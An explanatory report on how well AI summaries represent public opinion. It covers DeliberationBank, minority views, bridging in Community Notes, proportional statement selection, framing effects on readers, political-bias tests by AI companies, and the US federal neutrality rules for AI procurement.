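Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, built a dataset called DeliberationBank for this purpose. They collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, with 300 people answering each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether current tariffs would help or harm the country, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions.

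Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote down their own opinion on the question before seeing the summary. They then gave it four scores from 1 to 5 and compared it with a second summary. Zhu and colleagues used 80% of these assessments to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, which reads one person's opinion and a summary and predicts the scores that person would give. They tested it on the rest and on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work.

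| Score | What people rated | Judge's correlation with people, original questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | How well the summary reflects their own view | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Informativeness | How much useful information it gives | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Neutrality | Whether it is balanced and unbiased | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Policy approval | Whether policymakers should use it | 0.38 | 0.23 |

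They used the judge to score summaries by 18 models against every opinion being summarized. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' averages across the four scores ranged from 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. One point on the original five-point rating equals 0.125 on this scale, so the best and worst models differed by a little over half a point. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

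To study minority views, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They counted people as the minority if they said their opinion differed from that of most people in the country, and compared them with those who said it didn't or weren't sure. Every model represented the minority less well. The gap reached 0.08 for tariffs, about two thirds of a rating point, and was about 0.02 for AI. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models overlooked the minority on tariffs because it was small. Two questions are too few to test this, especially as one had two sides and the other was open-ended.

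This definition covers people who feel outnumbered, whether or not they are. A developer should also count how many people take each position and treat those who hold the rarer positions as a second minority, because the two groups may contain different people.

The automatic judge is the study's main weakness. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, so they account for roughly a quarter of the variation in those ratings. Random errors in the scores matter less when comparing groups of hundreds than when scoring one person. But the judge may also be biased against unusual opinions, which the overall correlation can't reveal. Such a bias could produce a gap between groups that the contributors themselves would not report.

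The evidence that the judge ranks models correctly is also weak. For representativeness, its ranking of the five original models had a correlation of 0.6 with the human ranking, and two random rankings of five items agree that well about one time in six. General-purpose models were worse judges. GPT-5 scored 0.42 on representativeness after seeing five worked examples, compared with 0.50 for DeliberationJudge. Because the correlations on new questions were low, a city summarising comments on a road charge would have to collect its own human ratings before relying on either judge.

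### The order of the input

Zhu and colleagues list input order among the biases of AI summaries, but found no consistent effect when they tested it on two models. Other studies have found that order can matter. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites work by Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) in which summaries of tweets could favour whichever dialect group came first. It also describes experiments from 2023 in which models used information at the beginning or end of a long input better than information in the middle.

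*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), on the other hand, put left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news articles first and found that the summaries' scores typically changed by less than 0.02. But the score, ROUGE-1, counts words that a summary shares with a reference text, so a summary could shift space from one side to the other without changing its score much. The effect of article order probably depends on the model and the length of the input, and it is easy to measure, so a developer should test for it instead of relying on any of these studies.

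### Newer tests on public comments

American federal agencies invite the public to comment on proposed rules, and at least seven say they use AI to help analyse the comments. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a proposed rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models correctly identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule 91% to 96% of the time. But when asked to name each comment's main argument in a word or two, all four gave equivalent answers for only 1.4% of the comments. For 78%, their four answers included three or four different arguments.

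A convenience-store worker wrote that the rule would leave shops with perishable food that spoils. One model labelled the comment "small store burden" and another "inventory waste". Both labels are fair, but they would give an official different pictures, because the first merges the worker's specific point with every other complaint from small shops. When the researchers supplied a list of 17 categories written by experts, all four models agreed on 30% of comments, and they matched a human reader's category only 41% to 70% of the time. The study covers one proposal, and one person labelled the comments in its closest comparison, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. It does show that a high score for detecting support and opposition is weak evidence that a summary keeps the arguments.

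When there are few comments, a model also can't safely supply the missing arguments. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments and asked models to write feedback on proposed rules. Only 18% to 30% of that feedback matched points from real comments. For most models, agreement was highest with government commenters (up to 68% of claims shared) and lowest with labour unions (as little as 26%).

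A model's summary can look good merely because the human-written text it is compared with covers few views. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), model-written statements generally covered more of the views within a Swiss party than the party's own press release did. But the party members were simulated, and a press release is meant to present a single position. User satisfaction is also a weak test. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), 72 people used a tool that summarises comments at council meetings and cites each one. The share who felt their voice was heard rose from 28% to 46%, but a tool that dropped a tenth of the comments might have had the same effect. The citations are more useful because they let contributors check what happened to their comments.

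### A test procedure

A summary can have a high average score even if it neglects a minority of contributors. Suppose summary A scores 0.70 with 90% of contributors and 0.20 with the other 10%, while summary B scores 0.62 with everyone. A has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.62, although it barely reflects the views of the 10%.

1. Score coverage for each contributor. Ask a random sample of contributors, including extra people from small groups, how well the summary reflects what they wrote. If a model does the scoring, check it against these answers separately for each group.
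2. List the distinct opinions in the input and mark which ones the summary contains. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a benchmark, PluralEval, that extracts opinions from discussions, clusters them, and has a model judge which clusters a response expresses.
3. Compare groups, and report the lowest group's score next to the average. Define the groups by position, by how people describe themselves, and by any characteristic that matters for the decision.
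4. Shuffle the input. Generate, say, twenty summaries from the same comments in different orders and twenty more in one fixed order. Summaries vary from run to run anyway, so only a larger variation in the first set points to an effect of order.
5. Insert a known minority opinion and see whether it survives.

The last step works best with a specific comment, such as the hospital cleaner's that no bus arrives before a 5 a.m. shift. The developer adds it to a copy of the input once, then five times in different words, then twenty times, and generates several summaries at each level. "Some residents raised concerns about transport" should count as losing the comment, because it is too vague to act on. The developer should also generate summaries without the comment, to check whether the model mentions early shifts anyway. If the comment survives in 6 of 20 summaries, the estimated survival rate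 is 30%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, so detecting small differences between models takes many more runs.

A one-page summary of 3,000 comments can't include everything, so a low survival rate for a single comment may be acceptable. The developer should decide beforehand how common or important an opinion has to be before leaving it out counts as a failure.

### Bridging

A system can select a few of the contributors' own statements instead of having a model write the summary. This keeps a minority's opinion in its original words, but the selection rule decides whether it appears. Bridging ranks statements by support across groups that usually disagree, not by total support. If 70% of the participants belong to one such group and 30% to another, a statement needs support from both groups to rank high.

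| Statement | Support in the 70% group | Support in the 30% group | Overall support | Support in the less favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 10% | 66% | 10% |
| Y | 65% | 60% | 63.5% | 60% |

A majority count picks X, which has 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66% support overall, while Y has 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 60% = 63.5%. Bridging picks Y, because Y has 60% support in the group that favours it less, compared with 10% for X. Reweighting the pool so that both groups count equally would also favour Y, by 62.5% to 50%. But reweighting would rank a statement with 100% and 30% support above Y, while this version of bridging would still pick Y.

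To apply the rule, a system has to know who belongs to which group. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, works this out from people's ratings. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the platform replaced a simple majority rule with bridging on 28 February 2022. The method is matrix factorisation, which explains a large table of ratings with a few numbers for each rater and each note:

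predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The system uses only the ratings. It chooses the values that make its predictions best fit those ratings, with a penalty for large values. Raters who tend to like the same notes end up with similar positions, usually on the same side of zero. The last term raises the predicted rating if the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note's helpfulness is what remains after the model accounts for this predictable partisan support. X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its position is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions.

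Suppose the support figures for the two statements are average ratings, the larger group is at +1 and the smaller at −1, and the average plus generosity is 0.2 for everyone. If we ignore the penalty, X's helpfulness *h* and position *p* must satisfy 0.2 + *h* + *p* = 0.9 and 0.2 + *h* − *p* = 0.1, so *h* is 0.30 and *p* is 0.40. For Y, *h* is 0.425 and *p* is 0.025, so only Y passes. The group sizes do not appear in these equations, so in this simplified case another thousand supporters from the larger group would not help X.

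Because of the penalty, a note also needs many ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that each note in effect starts with about nine ratings of zero. With *k* real ratings, its helpfulness is multiplied by *k*/(*k* + 9). Y would need about 144 ratings to reach 0.40, while a note with an unpenalised helpfulness of 0.50 would need 36. The penalty protects the system from a handful of early or coordinated ratings, but it delays notes and leaves many unpublished.

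### What evaluations of Community Notes found

The published notes are usually good. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate, and others in which notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45% to 62%. Outsiders can also check the system. *Request a Note* (2025) ran the selection algorithm and obtained the same status as X for 99.7% of notes.

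But X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that failed only the helpfulness threshold. A third of them would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Most will not get them, since 69% of the older notes in this group received no ratings after the third day. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on both sides, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 recent notes, this rule added 35,945 publications, and raters drawn from across the population found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's method published. The replay could not show how raters would behave if X adopted the rule.

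Raters may also adapt to the system. In September 2022 Twitter began to reward contributors whose ratings matched a note's eventual status, and made the right to write notes depend on this record. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between a rater's predicted agreement with a note and the actual rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. If people rate notes by what they expect others to approve, agreement across groups is weaker evidence. Twitter also changed owners in October 2022, so the new rule may not explain the whole shift.

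Placing people on a single line can miss other divisions between them. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X keeps only one dimension to avoid fitting accidental patterns. A note about road charges could win support from both left and right even though it pleases drivers and angers bus passengers.

### Proportional selection

Bridging finds statements that several groups can accept, but it may leave out what matters most to each of them. Social choice theorists have a different standard for choosing several statements, called justified representation. If *n* people choose *k* statements, every group of at least *n*/*k* people who all approve the same statement must include at least one person who approves at least one of the selected statements.

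Suppose 100 residents choose four statements. Seventy of them approve of the same five statements about reducing the charge, and the other thirty approve only of one about early-morning buses. If the four statements with the most approvals were chosen, all of them would be about reducing the charge. Justified representation requires the bus statement to be included, because the group of thirty is larger than *n*/*k*, which is 25 here. A group of twenty would have this guarantee only if the selection had at least five places.

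Justified representation is still a weak condition. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) repeats a standard example with three people and three places for statements. Two people approve of statements A and B, and the third approves of C and D. Selecting A, C and D satisfies justified representation but gives the third person two of the three places. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues) introduced balanced justified representation, which rules this out. It requires a way to assign the same number of people to each selected statement so that no group of *n*/*k* people all approve of some statement while none of them approves of the one they were assigned. If A, C and D are selected, one of the first two people must be assigned to C or D. That person approves of A but not of the assigned statement, and counts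 as a group because *n*/*k* = 1, so the selection fails.

Generative social choice applies this idea to statements that nobody has written yet. With 100 people and five statements, the process goes as follows.

1. A language model reads everyone's opinions and writes a statement that some group of 20 people would support as strongly as possible.
2. The model predicts how much each person agrees with it, and the system assigns the 20 most supportive people to that statement.
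3. The system sets those 20 aside and repeats the process with the rest until it has five statements.

The other eighty people can't outvote a group of twenty who agree, because each group of twenty uses up only one statement. Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting statements satisfy balanced justified representation if the model always finds the best statement and predicts agreement correctly. Real models do neither perfectly, so the proof doesn't guarantee this outcome in practice. In a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt "mostly" or "perfectly" represented by the five statements.

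Hafid and colleagues compared rules for selecting statements, using six questions about protests that the company Remesh had asked samples of the American public. Their main measure was the share of participants who approved none of the selected statements.

| Rule | What it selects | Result on the two most divisive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | The most popular statements | No better than random selection at representing people, and often repetitive |
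| Bridging | Statements with the highest support in their least favourable political group | Better than most approvals, and the most agreement across groups |
| Diversity | Statements that cover the range of opinion | Best coverage, and sometimes ahead of the proportional rules for larger selections |
| Proportional rules | Statements chosen to approximate justified representation | Fewest people left out when selecting only a few statements |

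Their own variant of the balanced rule, which also avoids near-duplicates, typically did best with two or three statements. No rule was best on every measure, and the proportional rules lost little agreement compared with choosing the most popular statements. The evidence is limited because each participant voted on only a few statements and a model inferred the other votes. Hafid and colleagues found similar results in complete votes from the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly. However, each group had only five statements to choose from, and they could not test bridging with this data.

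A report on a public consultation can use both approaches. It might open with one or two bridging statements that show where the groups agree, then give a proportional selection that shows what each sizeable group wants.

### When one side is right

Critics object that bridging can rank a correct view too low if only one side accepts it. Suppose the evidence shows that a charge raised traffic speeds, but 95% of the charge's supporters and only 15% of its opponents believe it. Bridging would rank this statement below a vague one that 60% of each group accepts. Alimohammadi and colleagues similarly criticise Community Notes for treating consensus as a proxy for truth when it judges its raters. *Two Fault Lines* cites a 13-country study that found Community Notes under-moderates polarising content around elections, when a missing correction may matter most.

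Defenders can reply that agreement between opponents is better evidence than agreement between allies, because opponents are less likely to share a bias. The accuracy of published notes supports this, but it doesn't measure how many correct notes the system fails to publish. Suppose half of all proposed notes are correct, and the system publishes 40% of the correct ones and 2% of the incorrect ones. Then about 95% of published notes are correct, but 60% of the correct notes never appear.

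X labels a withheld note as needing more ratings, not as false. Contributors can see that label, but most readers see only a post without a correction.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose that the system give more weight to raters whose ratings are more predictable, given their usual generosity and position. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority would keep their influence, which removes a reason to conform. The method predicted new ratings better than the existing one. But a rater can be consistently wrong, so predicting ratings better doesn't mean the method is better at finding the truth.

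The objection rules out using bridging alone to settle a factual question. A summary should report the measured speeds even if one side rejects them. Bridging is better suited to choosing among proposals, or among accurate wordings of a correction, where acceptance by both sides is part of what makes an answer good.

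## State what the result does and does not show

An accurate summary can still mislead readers about how much evidence it rests on. The sentence "The charge has cut traffic by about 8%" reads the same whether it comes from one study or twenty, and whether or not one of the researchers objected. Readers can take into account a human author's name, employer and known opinions. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that language models lack these signs of identity and often present answers as summaries of existing perspectives, so readers may mistake an answer for the scientific consensus.

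Few readers check the sources behind an AI answer. The Decoder reports that in a survey of 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The gap is partly because fewer people use chatbots for news. Citations can also lead readers to trust an answer without checking it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, participants in one study said they could trust an AI answer that cited CNN because they trusted CNN, often without opening the link.

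### Do people see AI answers as neutral?

Whether people see an AI as less biased depends on what they compare it with. *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) reports four experiments that showed 2,116 people arguments against their own views and varied only the stated source. Participants rated the source's bias at 5.06 on average when a message about universal healthcare supposedly came from an expert, and at 4.21 when the same message supposedly came from ChatGPT. They also thought the expert was more intent on persuading them (6.54 against 5.26).

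Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, expected a similar advantage for AI but didn't find one. They showed 2,011 Americans pairs of headlines with varying labels and asked which headline was more trustworthy and which they would rather read. Participants rated news attributed to AI as negatively as news from outlets on the opposing political side, and strongly preferred outlets on their own side.

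Lu and colleagues compared AI with people arguing a case, while Zoizner and colleagues compared it with news organisations, including ones the participants already liked. People may also think a machine has no political motives and still doubt that it can report the news. A developer therefore can't assume that people will trust an AI summary too much or too little, and would have to test this with the system's own users.

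### How framing shifts opinions

A summary can influence people whether or not they consider it neutral. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, and others had one that emphasised benefits or harms. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read either Wikipedia's summaries of a 1919 general strike and the student protests of 1968 or factually accurate ones by GPT-4o. The participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

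| Summary | Compared with | Shift in opinion, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasised benefits | No summary | 0.25 towards the benefits |
| Emphasised harms | No summary | 0.27 towards the harms |
| GPT-4o, default | Wikipedia | 0.14 in a liberal direction |
| GPT-4o, prompted to be liberal | Wikipedia | 0.28 in a liberal direction |
| GPT-4o, prompted to be conservative | Wikipedia | 0.13 in a conservative direction |

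A shift of 0.25 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. People who saw opposite summaries of the same health topic ended up about half a standard deviation apart. The summaries affected policy support less, and only those about harms had a clear effect. Harm summaries also changed attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle. These summaries were deliberately one-sided, so a summary that covered both benefits and harms would probably move people less.

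GPT-4o's default summaries had a smaller effect, but the prompts for them didn't ask for a slant. On a five-point scale from conservative to liberal, the average opinion was 3.57 after the default summaries and 3.47 after Wikipedia's. The comparison doesn't show which text was better balanced, because Wikipedia may be slanted too. But Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also tended towards liberal framing on a wide range of similar events.

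People may not notice this influence. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested Amazon's AI review summaries with 278 participants, who preferred ordinary users' reviews and often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), slanted search answers about ranked-choice voting strongly affected people's attitudes. The effect was larger for people who believed that machines are more objective than humans, and smaller for people who had already heard of the voting system.

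### Tests of political even-handedness

AI companies have begun to publish their own tests of political neutrality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair contains two requests for help written from opposing political positions, and a grader model checks whether the two replies are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

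The grader was a Claude model, so Anthropic checked it against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgments. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because two graders who each approved 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders' scores differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

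The test measures whether a model treats both sides evenly, not whether its claims are accurate, since two equally thorough essays can both be wrong. It could reward false balance, because a model that accurately reports lopsided evidence may lose points. A model can also argue both sides well and still favour one when it has to choose, which Barmettler's questionnaire could detect.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five versions of each topic that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A grader model scores each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults:

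- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side;
- refusing to answer without good reason.

The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI concluded that its models stay "near-objective" on neutral or slightly slanted questions. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT replies have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

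OpenAI's test is again mainly a test of impartial procedure, although checking for one-sided coverage comes closer to measuring whether an answer takes opposing views seriously. OpenAI left out web search, so the test can't detect a skewed choice of sources. A reply with a low score can also still influence opinion. GPT-4o's history summaries shifted readers' views, and a text can do that through what it emphasises without having any of the five faults. Shu and colleagues' experiment detects such effects, but it measures one text's influence relative to another's, which is not one of the three senses of objectivity.

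### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The United States government requires the language models it buys to be neutral. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which set two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

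The rules for applying these principles come from Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo from the White House budget office. New contracts must include terms on compliance, and an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. At a minimum, agencies must request four things from the vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use;
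- a document describing the model, system or data;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency may also ask for test results, such as those from paired political prompts, but the memo doesn't set a passing score. National security systems are exempt, though the memo encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

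Agencies were still putting the policy into practice in late 2026. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted its own contract language for AI. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version took effect on 19 October with some of the changes that industry had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued guidance on applying the two principles four days later (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

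Truth-seeking corresponds to objectivity as accuracy, and ideological neutrality to objectivity as impartial procedure. But the minimum requirements rely on documents and complaints, so a vendor can meet them without measuring either one. The neutrality principle also restricts only what developers do *intentionally*. A slant that came from unbalanced training text might not violate it, even if the slant affected every answer. Neither principle requires an answer to hold up against criticism from people with different assumptions.

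### Can a system be politically neutral at all?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that any answer on a political topic takes some kind of position, and that declining to answer can also help one side. For example, a chatbot that refuses to discuss a proposed road charge may help those who want to keep things as they are. Neutrality is often impossible even to evaluate. The training text and the people who rate a model's answers also introduce biases, often unintentionally.

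The paper nevertheless recommends approximating neutrality, since an approximation can be useful in some contexts even if the ideal is unreachable. This is convincing as long as developers describe the approximation in terms that others can check and criticise, such as "The model gave equally thorough help to both sides in 95% of 1,350 pairs", instead of just saying "the model is neutral". The impossibility argument is also weaker for questions of fact. Choosing to count cars instead of measuring pollution may favour one side, but after that choice, the number of cars doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

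### A reporting template

A general warning that AI may be biased is a poor substitute for details about a particular answer. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had GPT-4.1 talk with 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each of them held and argue for the view most economists accept. Without a warning, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When people first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by only 0.86 points, or 28% less. The warning made people more resistant to an answer most economists accept, though most of the persuasive effect remained.

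The template below gives readers specific reasons to rely on an answer or doubt it. The example again uses the forty documents about a congestion charge, and the user has asked whether the charge is working. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Type of question | Whether traffic fell is a question of evidence. Whether the charge is fair is a question of value. |
| Number of sources | 40 documents, 31 of which say that traffic fell. Thirty are opinion columns with no measurements of their own. The other ten take their figures from three origins. |
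| Effective number | 2.25, because two of the three origins use the same traffic counters and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. |
| Accuracy against the best single source | On 60 earlier road schemes with known results, the average of all origins missed by 3.4 points. Studies that compared a city with similar cities missed by 2.6, so the answer relies on the study of this kind. |
| Spread of answers | Falls of 5%, 6% and 14%. |
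| Strongest dissent | A columnist points out that roadworks began in the same week as the charge and may explain part of the fall. Nobody has tested this. |
| Who is missing | People who drive in from outside the city, whom the residents' survey did not cover, and anyone who wrote in a language other than English. |
| Value choices | The system judged "working" by the number of cars, not by pollution or journey times. It gives no verdict on fairness. |

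The strongest dissent is the objection that would change the answer most if it were correct, even if only one source raises it. Mentioning it need not make the answer less credible. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* found that people believed corrections of health misinformation slightly more when the text stated a counterargument and then rebutted it. But if nobody has an answer to the objection, the summary has to leave it open.

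Since so few readers follow links, the points that could change their minds belong in the answer itself, and the full table can go behind a link. The following answer leaves those points out:

> The 40 sources reviewed broadly agree that the congestion charge is working. Traffic has fallen by about 8%, although some drivers still worry about the cost. On balance, the charge is a fair and effective way to reduce congestion.

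An accurate answer from the same invented material would be longer:

> Traffic entering the centre has probably fallen by about 6% (95% interval: 2% to 10%), based on a study that compared the city with similar ones. Another found 5%. The council reports 14%, but it compared a school-term month with a holiday month. Roadworks that began in the same week may explain part of the fall, but nobody has checked. Residents disagree about whether the charge is fair. In a survey of 1,000, 48% said yes, often because the money pays for buses, and 41% said no, often because it costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. The survey did not include people who drive in from outside the city.

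The short answer is partly supported. Most of the forty documents say that traffic fell, and the average fall across the three origins is 8.3%. But the "40 sources" contain only three sets of measurements, and the average includes the council's faulty comparison. The short answer also reduces 41% of the residents surveyed to "some drivers", and their objection about poorer drivers to a vague concern about cost. Its last sentence calls the charge fair, which the traffic figures don't show.
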